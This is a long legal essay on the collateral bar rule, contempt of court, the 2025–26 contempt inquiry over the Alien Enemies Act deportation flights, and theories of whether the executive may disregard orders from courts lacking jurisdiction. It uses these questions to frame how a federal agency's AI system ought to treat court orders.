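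Five justices thought the Act did not apply when the government was the employer, so the order was valid. A different five said the criminal contempt would stand even if the Act did apply, because the judge could preserve existing conditions while deciding whether it applied. Only three justices accepted both reasons, and lower courts have disagreed about how much the second settled. The Court cut the union's fine to $700,000, with the rest payable only if the union still failed to comply. Justice Rutledge, dissenting, objected that an order to obey first and appeal later can decide the whole dispute, because a strike that stops for a few weeks may never restart.

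The hardest case for the rule is *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers planned marches against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. A city ordinance required a permit, and the commissioner in charge of the police had made clear they would not get one. Two days before Good Friday, a state judge heard only the city's side and issued an injunction forbidding them to march without a permit. The ministers marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking a court to lift the injunction, and the judge sentenced eight of them to five days in jail.

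The Supreme Court upheld the sentences, five to four. Justice Stewart wrote that "no man can be judge in his own case". Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the injunction largely repeated the ordinance, so the city had used a court order to take away the ministers' constitutional defence. A later ruling supported Brennan. One of the eight, Fred Shuttlesworth, had also been convicted under the ordinance for the Good Friday march, and in 1969 the Court overturned that conviction on constitutional grounds, but his contempt sentence for the same march stood.

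### When the party bound is an agency

In *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), the party under an injunction was a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It had planned to release reports of accidents involving television sets to Consumers Union, which had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The manufacturers sued, and a federal judge in Delaware barred the release. Consumers Union then sued in Washington, arguing that the commission was improperly withholding the reports.

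The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act lets courts order the release of records that an agency has "improperly" withheld, and Justice Marshall wrote that an agency does nothing improper by obeying an injunction. He reasoned that Congress had not meant agencies to commit contempt to comply with the Act. So if an official tells an AI system that a statute requires what a court has forbidden, the agency must take that conflict to a judge. Marshall took the rule from *Howat* and *Walker*. He stated it for an injunction from "a court with jurisdiction" and did not have to say what happens when the court lacks jurisdiction.

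Brennan's complaint in *Walker* has much less force when an agency must obey the order. The ministers stood to lose the chance to protest at Easter, and they had few lawyers and a hostile local court. The federal government has lawyers on call all night, and appeals courts can rule on its emergency requests within hours.

### How wide the exceptions are

Stewart left open an exception in *Walker* for an injunction that was "transparently invalid or had only a frivolous pretense to validity". He also said the case would be different if the ministers had gone to the Alabama courts and met with delay. The first exception must be narrow, because he accepted that the ordinance raised substantial constitutional questions and still upheld the sentences.

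The *Providence Journal* nearly widened the exception for transparently invalid orders. In 1985 a federal judge in Rhode Island temporarily barred the newspaper from publishing material from FBI wiretaps of a reputed crime boss. It published the next day, and the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. A panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, threw out the contempt finding because the ban on publishing news was transparently invalid. But in 1987 the full court added that a publisher must first make a good-faith effort to get emergency relief from an appeals court, and may publish only if it cannot get a timely decision. An agency with a disputed reading of a grants statute has a weaker claim than a newspaper with a strong First Amendment argument, so it should also have to seek emergency relief before disobeying an order.

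*Mine Workers* has a similar exception for a court whose claim to jurisdiction is frivolous. The exception might cover a federal judge who granted a divorce, but it does not cover one who accepts a contested argument about jurisdiction. As a rough test, an AI system could treat the claim as not frivolous if any appeals court has refused to stay the order or if judges have divided over the same jurisdictional question.

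The exception for people who cannot get timely review is clearest when obedience would cause harm that no appeal could undo. In *Maness v. Meyers* (1975), a Texas lawyer advised his client not to hand over subpoenaed magazines that might incriminate him. The trial judge held the lawyer in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger repeated the rule that people must promptly obey an order they think is wrong unless they get a stay, but he wrote that an order to reveal information is different because an appeals court cannot always "unring the bell".

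A witness who objects to a subpoena usually cannot appeal until a court has held the witness in contempt, so refusing to comply is a recognised way to get the objection heard. An AI system with a hard constraint against helping anyone disobey a court order could not assist with this route. The government needs it less than other litigants do. In *Nixon v. Sirica* (1973), the D.C. Circuit allowed President Nixon to challenge a subpoena directly through a writ of mandamus, a higher court's command to a lower one, because it thought making a president commit contempt first would be unseemly. An agency ordered to reveal secrets can ask for the same writ or for a stay, and an AI system could help draft either.

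### Why civil contempt usually falls with the order

The collateral bar rule applies to criminal contempt. Civil contempt provides relief to the side that won the order, and if the order turns out to be invalid, that side was never entitled to relief. Chief Justice Vinson accepted this in *Mine Workers*, writing that the right to such relief falls with an injunction "which events prove was erroneously issued". A criminal penalty punishes defiance of the court's authority, and that defiance has already happened by the time a higher court reverses the order.

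In *U.S. Catholic Conference v. Abortion Rights Mobilization* (1988), abortion-rights supporters had sued to end the Catholic Church's tax exemption, saying that the Church campaigned for political candidates. They subpoenaed documents from two organisations of Catholic bishops that were not parties to the suit. The bishops refused, and the judge fined each organisation $50,000 a day. On appeal, they argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, so the court had no jurisdiction.

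The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that those held in civil contempt for defying the subpoenas could challenge the court's subject-matter jurisdiction over the lawsuit. If a court lacks that jurisdiction, its subpoenas are void and a civil contempt finding based on them must be overturned. Justice Kennedy made an exception for subpoenas needed to determine whether the court has jurisdiction, using the same reasoning as Holmes in *Shipp*. The next year an appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue.

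An agency takes a risk if it disobeys an order because it expects to win on jurisdiction and so owe nothing in civil contempt. It cannot be sure of winning when it disobeys, and daily fines may begin before an appeals court rules. It also remains exposed to criminal contempt.

### California's different rule

In *People v. Gonzalez* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that a man charged with violating an injunction against a Los Angeles street gang could defend himself by attacking the injunction's constitutional validity. Someone bound by such an injunction in California can challenge it at once, or can disobey it and raise the challenge when charged, at the risk of punishment if the challenge fails. The court wanted to avoid forcing citizens to obey void orders.

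The California rule shows that courts can function without a strict collateral bar, but it would be a poor model for an AI system because it depends on a person who accepts the risk of jail. An AI system cannot go to jail, and the official who tells it to disobey might never be charged.

### The deportation flights of March 15, 2025

*J.G.G. v. Trump* has tested senior federal officials' duty to obey. On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows the removal of a hostile nation's citizens during a war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". The president declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was attacking the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, and ordered officials to remove its members. Five Venezuelans detained in Texas, who denied belonging to the gang, sued in Washington that night. The case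 went to Chief District Judge James Boasberg.

The D.C. Circuit's opinions in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2025) and *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026) give the times, which matter a great deal.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg forbids removing the five plaintiffs "from the United States", and officials return them to detention |
| 5:00 p.m. | A hearing begins, and the government's lawyer does not know whether any flights are planned |
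| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | During a break in the hearing, two planes leave Texas with other Venezuelans covered by the proclamation |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg extends the protection to everyone covered by the proclamation and gives an oral order |
| About 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg issues the written order |
| 7:36 p.m. | A third plane leaves, carrying only people whom the government says it could remove under other laws |
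| Shortly after midnight | The first two planes reach El Salvador after several hours at a military base in Honduras, and officials hand over most of the men |

In the oral order, Boasberg told the government's lawyer to inform his clients immediately that "those people need to be returned to the United States". He let the government choose between turning a plane around and keeping everyone on board. He also promised a written version, "so you don't have to race to write it down". The written order began "As discussed in today's hearing" and barred the government from "removing" members of the group under the proclamation for 14 days. It did not mention returning anyone or keeping anyone in American custody.

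The Supreme Court vacated the order on April 7, five to four, because the plaintiffs had to file habeas corpus petitions in Texas, where the government held them. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by handing the men to El Salvador. He reasoned that parties must obey even a void order until a court reverses it. He offered to drop the matter if the government took the men back into custody so that they could challenge their removal. El Salvador imprisoned them until July, then sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

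### The contempt inquiry

On August 8, 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel threw out Boasberg's finding, two to one, but the two judges in the majority had different reasons. Judge Katsas thought no one could be guilty because the written order was "clearly ambiguous" and courts resolve such doubts in favour of the accused. "Removing" people could mean taking them out of the country, which had already happened by 7:25 p.m., or giving up custody of them, which had not. Dictionaries, the Alien Enemies Act and Boasberg's own morning order all used the word for physical departure. The statements at the hearing suggested it meant giving up custody, but no transcript existed until the next day.

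Judge Rao objected to Boasberg's offer to drop the matter. Because the Supreme Court had vacated the order, Boasberg could no longer make the government comply with it, and Rao thought he was using the threat of prosecution to do so. She did not order him to end the inquiry. Judge Pillard dissented and thought Boasberg's oral commands were clear. Katsas replied that their clarity made it more striking that he had left them out of the written order.

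In November the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), although six of its eleven active judges thought Judge Boasberg had done nothing wrong. Judge Pillard and two colleagues thought rehearing unnecessary because the panel's ruling set no precedent and Boasberg could continue his inquiry. They cited *Walker* for the principle that the executive, like any other party, must obey court orders and take its disagreements to a higher court. Judge Millett would have reheard the case because, in her view, mandamus should not cut off a trial judge's work before the judge has ruled. Judge Pan, joined by Judge Childs, doubted that the ruling was harmless. They thought that stopping an inquiry into apparent defiance weakens the courts even if the judge can start again.

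Boasberg did resume his inquiry. The government said that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had decided to go ahead with the transfer after advice from senior government lawyers. Boasberg called two lawyers to testify to help him determine whether she had deliberately violated the order. One of them, Erez Reuveni, had left the Justice Department and accused its officials of misconduct in the case.

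On April 14, 2026, a second panel ordered Boasberg to stop, again by two to one. Rao now adopted much of Katsas's reasoning about "removing". She added that the judge already had enough to refer Noem for prosecution, and that questioning lawyers about national security decisions intruded on the executive. Judge Walker agreed and wrote separately about the promise that nobody needed to write the oral order down. He read it to mean that the written order would replace the oral one. He reasoned that the government had obeyed the oral order while it was in effect, because it let nobody off a plane between 6:45 and 7:25. After 7:25 only the written order counted, and it did not cover people who had already left the country.

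Walker's argument is neat, but I find it hard to reconcile with the opening words of the written order, which refer back to the hearing. The plaintiffs' *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (ACLU, 2026) objected that the ruling shielded officials from inquiry by a prosecutor as well as by the judge. Lederman's *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026) went further, accusing senior Justice Department officials of plotting to disable judicial review and the panel of effectively condoning it. On June 22 the full court vacated the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case (Eakin, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, 2026).

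The full court heard three hours of argument on September 29, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that a Justice Department lawyer said Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on. Millett asked why Boasberg could not first find out whether other officials deserved scrutiny. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026) reports that the judges often seemed deeply sceptical of the government's case but did not indicate when they would rule. The case was undecided in the latest reports, from the end of September. In a separate part of the litigation, Boasberg ordered the government in February 2026 to help some of the men return to pursue their challenges, and the Justice Department appealed, CBS News reported.

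### Wrong place or no power?

Both panels decided mainly on other grounds, so neither settled whether officials can be guilty of contempt if Boasberg's court lacked jurisdiction. The Supreme Court's short opinion supports both sides. The Court wrote that for this kind of habeas claim "jurisdiction lies in only one district", but also that "venue is improper in the District of Columbia". If the only defect was venue, Boasberg still had power over the case.

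Katsas considered the defect jurisdictional. Detainees have to sue the person who holds them, in this case the head of the Texas detention centre, and earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had treated the habeas rules as limits on personal jurisdiction. He relied on *Ex parte Fisk* (1885), in which a federal judge punished a man for refusing to give pretrial testimony that a statute did not allow the judge to demand. The Supreme Court held that both the order and the punishment were void. Even so, Katsas said it was unclear how a jurisdictional defect affects criminal contempt.

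Childs, dissenting in April, distinguished the habeas rule about whom to sue from the rule about where to sue. Under a 2022 D.C. Circuit decision, the first concerns personal jurisdiction and the second concerns venue. The Supreme Court had vacated the order because of where the plaintiffs sued, and Rao herself had described the defect as one of venue in August. On this point, Childs's reading seems better to me, though the Supreme Court's loose wording leaves room for Katsas's.

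Childs also argued that the label should not matter. In *Willy v. Coastal Corp.* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty for improper court filings in a case that the trial court had no jurisdiction to decide. The Court described *Mine Workers* as upholding criminal contempt even on the assumption that jurisdiction was missing. The Eleventh Circuit once wrote that people may violate an order "with impunity" if the court lacked jurisdiction. In 2007 it called that remark non-binding and, following *Willy*, upheld a contempt conviction in a case outside the trial court's jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit's older view, that missing jurisdiction is a complete defence, rests on a reading of *Mine Workers* that it admitted was shaky.

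Boasberg's order is also close to the kind Holmes had in mind in *Shipp*. It was temporary, and Boasberg issued it within hours to keep the men within reach of a court while he considered their case. The same reasoning would give less support to a permanent injunction from a judge who had already decided, wrongly, that the court had jurisdiction.

### What was binding at 7:25 p.m.

Suppose Homeland Security had used an AI system that evening to check passenger lists and to send El Salvador the confirmations it needed before taking custody. Everyone agreed that the written order barred the government from flying any more members of the protected group out of the country under the proclamation. The third plane left eleven minutes after that order. The system would have had to confirm that the government could remove each passenger under some other law before clearing the plane.

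The judges disagreed about the men already abroad. On Rao's reading, the system could have sent the confirmations. On Walker's, it would have had to withhold them from 6:45, when the oral order took effect, until 7:25. Boasberg and Childs would have required it to withhold them all night, because the order covered any transfer to foreign custody. Pillard's view of the oral commands leads to the same result.

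Katsas decided only that the order was too unclear to support a conviction, and he accepted that there was "some force" in Boasberg's reading, so his opinion does not settle what the system should do. If the system had looked for a crime and found none, it would have helped with the handover. But it would have asked what the judge had ordered, and a Justice Department lawyer had already told the agencies not to let the men off the planes in El Salvador. Katsas gave that message little weight because criminal contempt depends on an objective reading of the order, but the message would still have been the best evidence available to the system.

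The argument that Boasberg's court lacked jurisdiction would have freed the system from the entire order, including its protection for people still in Texas. At 7:25 no court had accepted that argument, and the government's lawyer had acknowledged at the hearing that the government was under a restraining order. A divided Supreme Court ruled 23 days later that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong place.

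The system should therefore have withheld the confirmations and told the agency's lawyers to ask Boasberg what he meant. The lawyers had more than four hours before the planes reached El Salvador. Waiting would have caused real problems, since hundreds of Salvadoran security officers were assembling at the airport and Katsas worried about judges interfering in a counter-terrorism operation while it was under way. But Boasberg had said at the hearing that he would have no jurisdiction to require the men's return once they were off the planes. If he had allowed the handover, the government could have completed it the next day.

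## Whether the executive may disregard a court that lacked jurisdiction

The collateral bar rule determines when a court may punish disobedience. But the President heads a separate branch of government and may therefore have a right that a union or a newspaper lacks, the right to disregard an order after deciding that the court had no jurisdiction. An official who tells an AI system to ignore a void order may be relying on that claim, and serious scholars have defended versions of it.

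### Baude's argument

William Baude, now a law professor at the University of Chicago, worked out the most careful version from the original meaning of Article III. Baude (2008), in *The Judgment Power*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The judicial power that Article III gives to federal courts is the power to issue judgments that bind the parties. It is more than a power to advise the President.
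2. A judgment binds the parties even if the judge misread the law or got the facts wrong.
3. Courts have this power only over cases and parties within their jurisdiction.
4. The President must therefore enforce a mistaken judgment from a court that had jurisdiction, but may ignore a judgment from a court that did not.

One branch of American government can usually correct another's legal mistakes. Courts refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes, and many lawyers think the President may refuse too. Baude explained why court judgments are an exception by comparing the powers the Constitution grants to Congress and the courts. Congress may legislate only on listed subjects, so a law on any other subject has no force. The courts may decide only listed kinds of case, but the Constitution doesn't specify which side should win, so a judge who decides a listed case wrongly has still used the power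 it grants. A judgment in any other kind of case would have no force, for example if a federal trial court in California tried to preside over a president's impeachment.

Baude found the same two-part rule in the lectures of James Wilson, one of the first Supreme Court justices. Wilson taught in 1790 that a sheriff must carry out a court's writ without disputing its validity, but must judge "at his peril" whether the court had jurisdiction. Early presidents mostly acted as if they accepted the duty to obey. In 1802 Attorney General Levi Lincoln thought the Supreme Court had misread a treaty in ordering the return of a captured ship, but he advised that its decision was binding in that case. In 1809 the governor of Pennsylvania asked President Madison to stop a federal judgment that the state was resisting, and Madison replied that he had no authority to do so.

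An early example of the exception came in 1808, when a federal court ordered a customs collector to enforce President Jefferson's trade embargo using his own judgment rather than Jefferson's instructions. Jefferson's Attorney General answered that the court had no jurisdiction to issue such an order. Baude inferred that Jefferson did not think he could ignore an order merely because it was wrong, since he would not then have needed a jurisdictional argument. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, warned that people could still sue the collectors for damages.

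This history supports the duty to obey better than it supports the exception. Jefferson's Attorney General was arguing for his own side. Wilson's remark about the sheriff directly supports the exception, but most of Baude's other evidence comes from courts that refused to honour another court's void judgment. That does not show that an official may do the same before any court has considered the question.

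Baude's argument also covers only courts whose power comes from Article III. He gave state and foreign courts as examples of those he set aside, but the limit also excludes the Tax Court and the other Article I courts. He did not say whether presidents ought to use the power he described.

### The rivals on either side

Michael Stokes Paulsen, another law professor, thinks the President's power may be much wider. Paulsen (1993), *The Merryman Power and the Dilemma of Autonomous Executive Branch Interpretation*, starts with an example most lawyers accept, in which Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798 because he thought the Act unconstitutional, although judges had upheld it. Paulsen argued that if Jefferson could do this because the branches are equals, a president can also refuse to carry out a judgment that rests on a misreading of the Constitution, and that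 if a president cannot refuse, Jefferson's pardons were also improper in principle. He saw "no defensible middle ground" and did not choose a side in that article, but in later work, which Baude answers at length, he argued for the power to refuse. He named this power after *Ex parte Merryman*, a Civil War case whose meaning these authors still dispute.

Baude's reply on pardons is convincing. The Constitution expressly lets the President cancel a criminal conviction, and he can do so for any reason, without anyone deciding that the court was wrong. No clause gives him a similar power over an injunction.

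Gary Lawson and Christopher Moore would let the President disregard a judgment only if it is clearly wrong. Baude objected that the exceptions in the old law of judgments depended on formal matters such as jurisdiction, not on how bad the court's reasoning was.

In *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* (2025), Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith writes that practice has stayed far from Paulsen's theory. Several presidents have claimed a right to interpret the Constitution for themselves, but the more widely held version of that claim still requires them to obey the judgment in each case. According to Goldsmith, no president has ever defied a Supreme Court judgment.

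The view at the other extreme is that judgments bind the President without exception. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The President's Duty To Obey Court Judgments* takes this view, stating that once a court issues a final judgment, the President must comply "even if he vehemently disagrees". Baude would agree if the judgment were wrong on the merits, so the statement does not distinguish his view from this one.

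In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. To have jurisdiction, it first had to find that a state had standing, meaning an injury of the kind that lets someone sue in federal court. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, called that finding "lawless" in *What Vice President Vance Did—and Didn't—Say About Judicial Power* (2025), but he still considered the ruling binding. He thinks the remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal or, when the Supreme Court itself is wrong, some other lawful way of overturning it. If Vladeck is right about standing, Baude's theory would have allowed Biden to cancel the debts despite the ruling.

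The executive branch has not openly claimed even Baude's narrower power in recent litigation. When the Supreme Court heard *Trump v. CASA* in 2025, the government's lawyer pledged to respect the Court's judgments and opinions, which Goldsmith's *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* (2025) calls historic. But the pledge concerned the Supreme Court, and most orders that reach a federal AI system will come from district courts. Adrian Vermeule of Harvard has argued that the President should disobey some district court orders.

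In practice, compliance has also been less consistent than the pledge suggests. In July 2025 a Justice Department official wrote that the administration "has always complied with all court orders". Baude, Bray and Levy (2026), in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, considered this a gross overstatement. According to a *Washington Post* count they cited from the same month, the administration had been accused of defying or frustrating courts in 57 of the 165 lawsuits it had lost. They thought some of the accusations were debatable but the general picture was right.

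### Baude's second lawsuit

The weak point in Baude's argument is that someone has to decide whether the court had jurisdiction. A court that makes this decision can give itself power it never had, but leaving it to the President lets him escape any judgment by finding a jurisdictional defect.

Under *Durfee v. Duke*, a court's finding that it has jurisdiction generally binds parties who had a fair chance to contest it. Baude found something "constitutionally fishy" in letting a court settle its own jurisdiction in the case where its jurisdiction is in doubt. He suggested that only a court in a later case should be able to settle the question for good. Under his approach, an official who doubted the first court's jurisdiction could refuse to comply. The winning side would then bring a second case, perhaps for damages, for an order enforcing the first judgment, or for contempt. If the official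 disputed the second court's jurisdiction too, there could be a third case.

Baude defended this with an example based on diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. Suppose a court has jurisdiction over a case with enormous political consequences only if the plaintiff is a citizen of a particular state. The court finds that he is and decides the case, but the President disagrees about his citizenship and ignores the judgment. The plaintiff then asks a federal court to declare the first judgment valid. His citizenship may be a close question, but whether it gave the first court jurisdiction is plainly a matter of federal law, which federal courts can decide whoever the parties are. The second court therefore clearly has jurisdiction, and a president could reject its answer only in bad faith.

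Baude's other example changes the outcome of *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). In the actual case, William Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order Jefferson's administration to hand over his commission as a justice of the peace, and the Court held that it had no jurisdiction to do so. Baude imagined that the Court had issued the order and Jefferson had rejected it for lack of jurisdiction. Marbury could only have asked the same court for another such order, and Jefferson would have made the same objection. The justices could have done nothing but "hurl writ after writ". Baude was not sure this would be a bad result, because a court that stretches its jurisdiction to implausible limits may fail to persuade anyone. He added that district courts now have broader powers, which would make Marbury's problem easier to solve.

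Baude called his criticism of the *Durfee* rule "much more tentative" than his main argument and said it needed a great deal more research. He admitted that the scheme looks "needlessly duplicative and basically silly" at first sight, and said only that he preferred it to the alternatives he had considered so far. One alternative was to make the executive's view of jurisdiction final, but he had not yet seen an argument reconciling this with the law. He also said that his main thesis did not depend on the second lawsuit. That may be true as constitutional theory, but a right to ignore void orders gives an AI system no guidance until someone has authority to say which orders are void.

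### Why the second case may not settle it

The proposal depends on the jurisdictional question getting easier each time. In *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis* (2013), Baude suggested that the branches may find it easier to agree on which court has power than on who should win. He thought that even if they do not, splitting the dispute into smaller parts lets each branch gauge the other's resolve.

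Recent disputes over federal grants look more like his *Marbury* example than his diversity example. If the government had ignored Judge McMahon's judgment on the humanities grants and the grantees had sued again to enforce it, the United States would again have been the defendant and could have made the same Tucker Act argument. Because that argument rests on the government's immunity from suit, the government can repeat it at every stage, and the grantees would be no better able to answer it in the second case.

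The second case would also take time. If an agency stopped obeying an order and did not appeal, the winning side could not appeal either, because it had already won. It also could not go straight to a higher court for an order against the officials. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal website, such a request is functionally a new lawsuit, which courts of appeals have no power to hear. The winning side would have to start again in a district court.

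The word "jurisdiction" also has "many, too many, meanings", as the Supreme Court complained in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), and the Court's efforts to narrow it have been uneven. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), it held, five to four, that a statutory deadline for appeals was jurisdictional, so a man who filed a few days late with a judge's permission lost his appeal. Under Baude's theory, if an appeals court overlooked such a delay and ruled against the government, the President could ignore the ruling.

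Federal courts also sometimes say they lack jurisdiction over frivolous claims. Under that rule, an official who thought the other side's case was frivolous could call the judgment void. Baude saw this danger and hoped the Supreme Court would stop treating frivolousness as jurisdictional.

Paulsen made the broadest version of this objection, which is that a president could reason that courts have no power to decide cases wrongly, so every wrong judgment is outside their power. Baude answered that no competent lawyer of the founding era thought about judgments that way. This is a good answer about what the law was, but it would do little to restrain an official who wants to disregard an order.

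Ilan Wurman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who supports Baude's position, shows how broadly the category can be read. In *Trump v. the Courts*, a 2025 essay for City Journal, he argued that the President may disregard an order from a court without jurisdiction. He wrote that judges exceed their authority when they issue injunctions that protect people who were not parties, or injunctions for plaintiffs with no cause of action, meaning no legal right to sue over the matter. One of his examples was an order returning control of National Guard troops to California's governor.

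But the Supreme Court said in *Steel Co.* that the lack of a valid cause of action does not ordinarily deprive a court of jurisdiction, and in *CASA* it narrowed universal injunctions without calling them void. An official who adopted Wurman's categories could disregard a large share of the injunctions issued against the government in 2025.

Wurman wrote that there is "no clear answer" when a court and a president each have a plausible case on jurisdiction, and that it is better not to force the question. In a later talk, *Are District Courts a Threat to the Republic?*, he praised presidents for giving way when jurisdiction was "reasonably disputable". Baude's recent work also gives officials little encouragement to disregard courts. He and his colleagues described the jurisdictional questions in recent clashes as "far from obvious", and thought it had become hard to see the lower courts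 as the branch exceeding its authority.

### When the one who disregards is an AI system

Wilson's sheriff had one writ to execute, and if he was wrong about the court's jurisdiction, the injured person could sue him personally. An AI system has no money to lose, and the law of official immunity may protect the people who instruct it. The system can also repeat the same decision many times before anyone has drafted a complaint. The restraining order over teacher-training grants lasted 25 days. A system that ignored it and took 500 actions a day would have taken 12,500 actions in that time.

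A simple calculation shows what the large number changes. Let *q* be the probability that the court really lacked jurisdiction. Let *h* be the harm from one act that defies a valid order, and *d* the harm from holding back one act because of a void order. Disregarding the order causes expected harm of (1 − *q*) × *h* per act, and waiting causes *q* × *d*. Disregarding it does less harm only if

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *h* / *d*.

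If defying a valid order and obeying an invalid one are equally harmful, the executive can justify disregarding an order when the court more likely than not lacked jurisdiction. But defying a valid order may be much more harmful. If it means sending someone to a foreign prison, 19 times as harmful seems a modest estimate, and even at that ratio the probability that the court lacked jurisdiction has to be above 95 percent.

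The number of acts multiplies both kinds of harm, so it cancels out of the formula. Speed alone is therefore no reason to obey, and a system that wrongly stops thousands of benefit payments also does a lot of damage. But speed makes a bad estimate of *q* more harmful, and under Baude's scheme the side that wants to disregard the order makes that estimate. The formula also leaves out any general harm to the courts' authority.

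Speed also removes a check that Baude's account assumes. When several hundred officials receive the same doubtful instruction, some will call a lawyer and a few may refuse, which gives the two branches time to test each other's resolve. A single AI system applies one reading everywhere at once. The second lawsuit is a poor remedy afterwards, because thousands of people would have to learn what had happened and find lawyers. Even if they won, money would not repair every harm.

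### Three choices of who decides

A rule for a federal AI system could let the agency declare an order void. This is closest to Baude's theory, and the designers could add safeguards, such as requiring a signed opinion from the Attorney General, which would at least show who was responsible. But the government already argues in many of its cases that the court lacks jurisdiction, so its lawyers could often turn an existing brief into the opinion. The constraint would then fail in the disputes it was designed for.

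The rule could instead let the AI system decide whether the court had jurisdiction, but no statute gives an AI system that authority. The system might read the cases more thoroughly than a hurried official, and it has no budget to protect. However, its agency chooses its instructions and supplies many of its facts, and an official could keep arguing until it agreed. Even if it correctly predicted a reversal, the order would bind the agency until the reversal came. The people affected also might never learn that the system had made the decision.

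The remaining choice is to let only a court decide. The system would treat an order as binding until the issuing court, or another court with the power to do so, suspended it, set it aside or declared it void. This keeps much of Baude's idea, since a court other than the first can still have the last word on jurisdiction. But the agency would have to go to court before disregarding the order, whereas under Baude's scheme the party that won the order has to sue afterwards. The agency is better placed to carry that burden because it has lawyers on call.

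Under a court-only rule, an agency will sometimes lose days or weeks to an order that was void from the start. If Baude is right, the system will then be refusing to help with something the President is entitled to do. The delay should be shortest in the absurd cases, where a higher court is likely to act fastest. Wurman's clearest example, a judge who publishes an opinion against the President when nobody has sued, should cause no difficulty, because the system can tell without a theory of jurisdiction that there is no case and that no party has been ordered to do anything.

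The rule also limits only the AI system. Officials who are sure that a court had no jurisdiction can still send the letters themselves, under their own names and, like Wilson's sheriff, at their own risk.

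## State court orders against federal officers

If only a court can release an agency from an order, it matters which courts can command the agency. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts do, and their judges routinely issue injunctions, subpoenas and writs, but they often have no power over federal officers. The Supreme Court has considered each remedy separately instead of adopting a single rule for all state orders, and it has declined to decide whether state courts can issue injunctions against federal officers.

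### Mandamus

A writ of mandamus commands an official to perform a legal duty. In *McClung v. Silliman* (1821), a man claimed the right to buy a tract of federal land in Ohio. The register of the federal land office refused him the documents, believing someone else already had a right to the land. The claimant asked a federal court for mandamus, but Congress had not given that court the power to issue the writ. He then tried an Ohio court, which decided that it had power over the register but rejected his claim.

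The Supreme Court held that the Ohio court had no such power. Justice Johnson wrote that a federal officer's conduct "can only be controlled by the power that created him". Congress had not let the federal trial courts issue this writ, and he saw no reason to think it had left the writ to the states. The claimant could still sue for damages or for the land.

*McClung* is still the law. If a state judge orders the Social Security Administration to approve a benefit claim, an AI system that handles claims should pass the order to the agency's lawyers and not carry it out.

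### Habeas corpus

A writ of habeas corpus orders a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and justify the detention. *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) arose when federal authorities in Milwaukee accused Sherman Booth of helping a fugitive slave escape from a deputy marshal. A justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court issued the writ and freed Booth because he thought the Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional. After a federal jury convicted Booth, the full state court freed him again and told its clerk to ignore the U.S. Supreme Court's order to send it the case record.

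Chief Justice Taney, writing for a unanimous Court, reversed both decisions. He said that a marshal who receives a state writ must tell the state court by what authority he holds the prisoner. The marshal must then keep the prisoner, refuse to obey the state court, and resist with force if state officers try to take the prisoner away. Taney called an attempt to enforce a court's orders beyond its jurisdiction "lawless violence".

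The duty to reply is easy to overlook. An AI system that deleted every state writ unread would violate Taney's requirement to reply, even though it followed his rule against obeying the writs.

*Ableman* did not end the practice. *Ableman's Shadow* recounts that during the Civil War, several state supreme court justices in New York and Pennsylvania argued against reading the decision too broadly. Some courts applied it only to prisoners whom the federal government held under undisputed lawful authority, so state judges could still act whenever someone disputed that authority.

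The Supreme Court rejected this limit in *Tarble's Case* (1872). Edward Tarble enlisted in the army at Madison, Wisconsin, in July 1869 under the name Frank Brown. His father asked a Dane County court commissioner, a local official, for a writ, which state law allowed the commissioner to issue. He said that Edward was under 18 and had enlisted without his father's consent. Lieutenant Stone, the recruiting officer, brought Tarble before the commissioner but denied that the commissioner had jurisdiction. Stone said that Tarble had sworn he was 21, had since deserted, and was awaiting a military trial. The commissioner heard witnesses and ordered Stone to release Tarble at once. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the order.

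Justice Field's opinion reversed it. He reasoned that each state contains two governments, each independent in its own sphere, and that neither may extend its judicial orders into the other's sphere. The exception is that the national government's authority prevails in a conflict until the federal courts decide which government is right. A state judge must therefore refuse the writ if the application shows that a federal officer holds the prisoner under "claim and color" of federal authority, meaning that the officer asserts such authority and appears to have it. This applies even if the detention may be illegal, because only a federal court can decide whether it is.

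Field also had practical reasons. Probably every county had at least one official who could issue these writs, and the recent war had shown that many people were eager to obstruct the government. If one commissioner could discharge a soldier, they all could. An appeal might take years, and by then the soldier would be gone. In Tarble's case, more than two years passed between the commissioner's order and the Supreme Court's decision.

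State judges kept a limited power to ask questions. If the application did not show who held the prisoner, the judge could require an explanation and inspect the papers to make sure the officer was acting in good faith and not pretending to have federal authority.

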